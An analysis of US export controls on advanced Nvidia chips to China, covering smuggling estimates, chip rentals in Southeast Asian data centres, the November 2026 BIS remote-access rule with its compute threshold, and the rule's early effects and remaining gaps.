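The research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure on November 12, 2026. Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, not counting Nvidia's special versions for China, such as the H20. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) repeated the figure in *No Red Flags* on December 4 with some of the evidence, and other outlets then reported it as a new finding.

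SemiAnalysis compares how many chips the supply chain ships with how many it can find in data centres outside China, and treats the gap as evidence of smuggling. An error in either count changes the size of the gap. For example, if an analyst overlooked data centres outside China that had bought 2% of what Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, about $2 billion of chips would be wrongly counted as smuggled. SemiAnalysis sells its model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check for such errors.

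In trade statistics, China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so the gap suggests that most of these servers passed through other countries. That isn't illegal in itself, and the trade category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, which is far too much for ordinary servers but about right for ones with eight top Nvidia chips. The researchers estimate this trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

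At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. These would draw between 0.28 gigawatts (if all were H200s) and 0.42 gigawatts (if all were B300s), so the public statistics support roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the chips could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, but for those readers have to trust SemiAnalysis's private data. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

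The 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H200s or 800,000 B300s. (Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives up to 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each.) Either the H200s or the B300s would provide more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even a quarter of them would provide several times what China has received under the H200 licences.

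Smuggled chips have drawbacks that these totals don't show. The buyer pays a premium, can't openly ask Nvidia for repairs, and may get chips in small batches that are hard to combine into one cluster. These chips suit inference and smaller experiments better than the largest training runs, for which Chinese companies had an easier option.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia and use it over a network. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power this way is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country.

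Renting lets a developer use the same chips as an American competitor, at the same speed. Distance hardly slows training, because the chips exchange gradients inside the data centre and only the training text and the finished model have to travel. At four bytes per token, the training text for DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 59 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in 13 hours. Larger datasets can be flown in on hard drives. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes, which would have taken 44 days to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Their company had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia.

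*Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that by 2026, giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen most of this system, for good reasons. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese developers use Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knows it. Blackwell is a generation newer than anything the January 2026 policy lets those developers buy.

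Renting servers was often little different from owning them. Megaspeed bought servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If Alibaba had owned the servers, exporting them would have required a licence. Because it was only a customer and a lender, the arrangement could be legal even though Alibaba got much the same use of the chips.

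Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips, which counts of Chinese-made and licensed chips leave out, together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, these chips would help explain why Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The estimate is uncertain because companies rarely say where they train their models.

Outsiders may know little about the hardware behind a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites from Bloomberg, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China that belong to a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the servers reached China illegally, which makes this case different from renting servers in Malaysia. The filings don't link the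 servers to a particular model, so they don't establish which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, or where. K3's performance is therefore poor evidence either that Chinese developers manage well with permitted chips or that they depend on banned ones.

### The guidance of May 2026

BIS first restricted Chinese companies' ability to own chips abroad. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to these companies and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The AI diffusion framework moved this requirement into its worldwide licence system. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

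A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that it had not. A note from the law firm CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), describes this as clearing up an ambiguity rather than creating a new limit. BIS also wrote that legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

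The guidance did not cover rentals. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba needed a licence to receive a B300, but a Malaysian-owned company could receive the same chip without one and rent it to Alibaba.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with its rule on remote access. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

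The rule controls the chips and does not forbid renting as such. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of the chips involved) to companies from restricted countries or Macau. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster points out several features that make the requirement hard to avoid. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world and treats linked ones as a single data centre. It also covers later changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence before giving Chinese customers more than the threshold. Building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for foreign goods with small amounts of American content.

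Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they risk losing access to future American chips. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of online shops and social media, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat.

The second main part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so Microsoft, for example, can still equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without this licence. The exemption doesn't cover the limit on providing computing power to Chinese companies.

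BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories. TSMC and other manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. Huawei got nearly 3 million dies from TSMC through another company, so the factory provisions could matter as much for Chinese chipmaking as the remote access provisions do for renting.

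### What the threshold allows

A data centre can provide companies from restricted countries with about 760 H200s or 215 B300s before it needs a licence. That many H200s would fill 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, and that many B300s would fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Megaspeed's 86,000 audited chips would be more than 100 times the threshold if they were all as fast as an H200 and were in one data centre.

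The next table shows what a developer could do with either cluster, again assuming that the chips sustain 35% of their BF16 peak.

| | 760 H200s | 215 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Time to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 | 145 days | 225 days |
| Time to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 months | 22 months |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3,600 | 1,700 |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, within the range Nvidia gave for frontier models in 2025, would take the H200s about 12 years. The threshold therefore rules out frontier pretraining in a single data centre, but it allows a developer willing to wait to repeat the 2024 DeepSeek-V3 run.

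The older H200 is the better choice for training in FP8 because more than a third of the B300's TPP comes from FP4, which counts against the allowance even though the training run doesn't use it. B300s would be better only for training mostly in FP4, where the 215 B300s have a combined peak speed about twice that of the 760 H200s in FP8. The H200s also have more than twice the total memory bandwidth, which helps with generating text.

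Post-training fits under the threshold much more easily. In a month, 760 chips provide about 550,000 chip-hours, more than a hundred times what DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training. Reinforcement learning has come to use much more compute since then, but a cluster of this size is still useful for it and for experiments with new methods. A company could pretrain on Ascend chips at home and do part of the post-training abroad.

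Like the TPP thresholds for single chips, the 12,000,000 figure is fixed while chips and methods improve. It holds up better against faster chips, which don't help a renter much because the renter then gets fewer of them. Better training methods still help, since they produce a better model from the same number of operations.

### First effects

Investors reacted before BIS had published anything. On November 13, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. After the rule came out, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that investors were still in the market but had become more selective. Another source, a former manager of a data centre project in Malaysia, thought that up to half of the contracted future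 capacity in Southeast Asia might never materialise. He said operators had reserved electricity for Chinese customers because the profit could outweigh the penalty for not using it.

Supply slowed too. The South Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order, and some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to train more at home and use foreign data centres mainly for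 inference.

On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Malaysia then told its data centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

These reactions come from the first three weeks, and nobody yet knows how freely BIS will grant licences. Some of the stopped projects may resume with other customers. Existing tenants have until February, so Chinese developers have hardly begun to lose computing power.

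### Objections from industry and host countries

SemiAnalysis is convinced that smuggling is widespread but opposed stopping the rentals. Patel and colleagues argue that when Chinese developers rent abroad, American companies earn the profits, and the US government can monitor the developers and cut them off almost instantly. A chip inside China offers none of these advantages. Renting also makes China slightly less eager to use its own chips, and American startups benefit from the models and software that Chinese developers publish.

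The argument about cutting off access is a good one, because under the rule BIS could give tenants 90 days' notice, which it could never do for chips in Shanghai. But when the lease ends, the developer keeps any model it trained on the rented cluster. It is also doubtful that monitoring works, because data centre owners can see how much computing power a customer uses but can't easily see what it is for, and they don't want to lose the customer.

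The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". This matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions and may now fear penalties. The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

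The host countries have a lot of investment at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of South-east Asia's appeal to its neutrality and willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing.

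Neither Malaysia nor Singapore has openly defied the rule. Malaysia's trade minister said that operators should comply. Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Both countries have reason to be careful, because BIS threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. In the long run, though, a country that needs American permission for every large chip order has more reason to consider Chinese suppliers, if they ever have enough chips to export.

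### Remaining gaps

The threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group, not to a customer's total worldwide use, so how much one company can rent will depend partly on how strictly BIS interprets "linked". The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows, so a tenant that hides its real owner could still gain access. BIS demands thorough checks on customers and their owners, but the Megaspeed case shows how long questions about them can remain unresolved, even when Nvidia and two governments are looking into them.

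The exemption for recommender systems is hard to police because the same chips can train a language model. Software that detects AI training has worked well only in tests where nobody tried to fool it.

Data centres in the United States are a larger gap in the controls. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to chips that never leave the United States. Patel and colleagues expect Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act or something similar. The House has approved the bill, which would let BIS regulate remote access as well as chip shipments. Lawmakers are also trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill.
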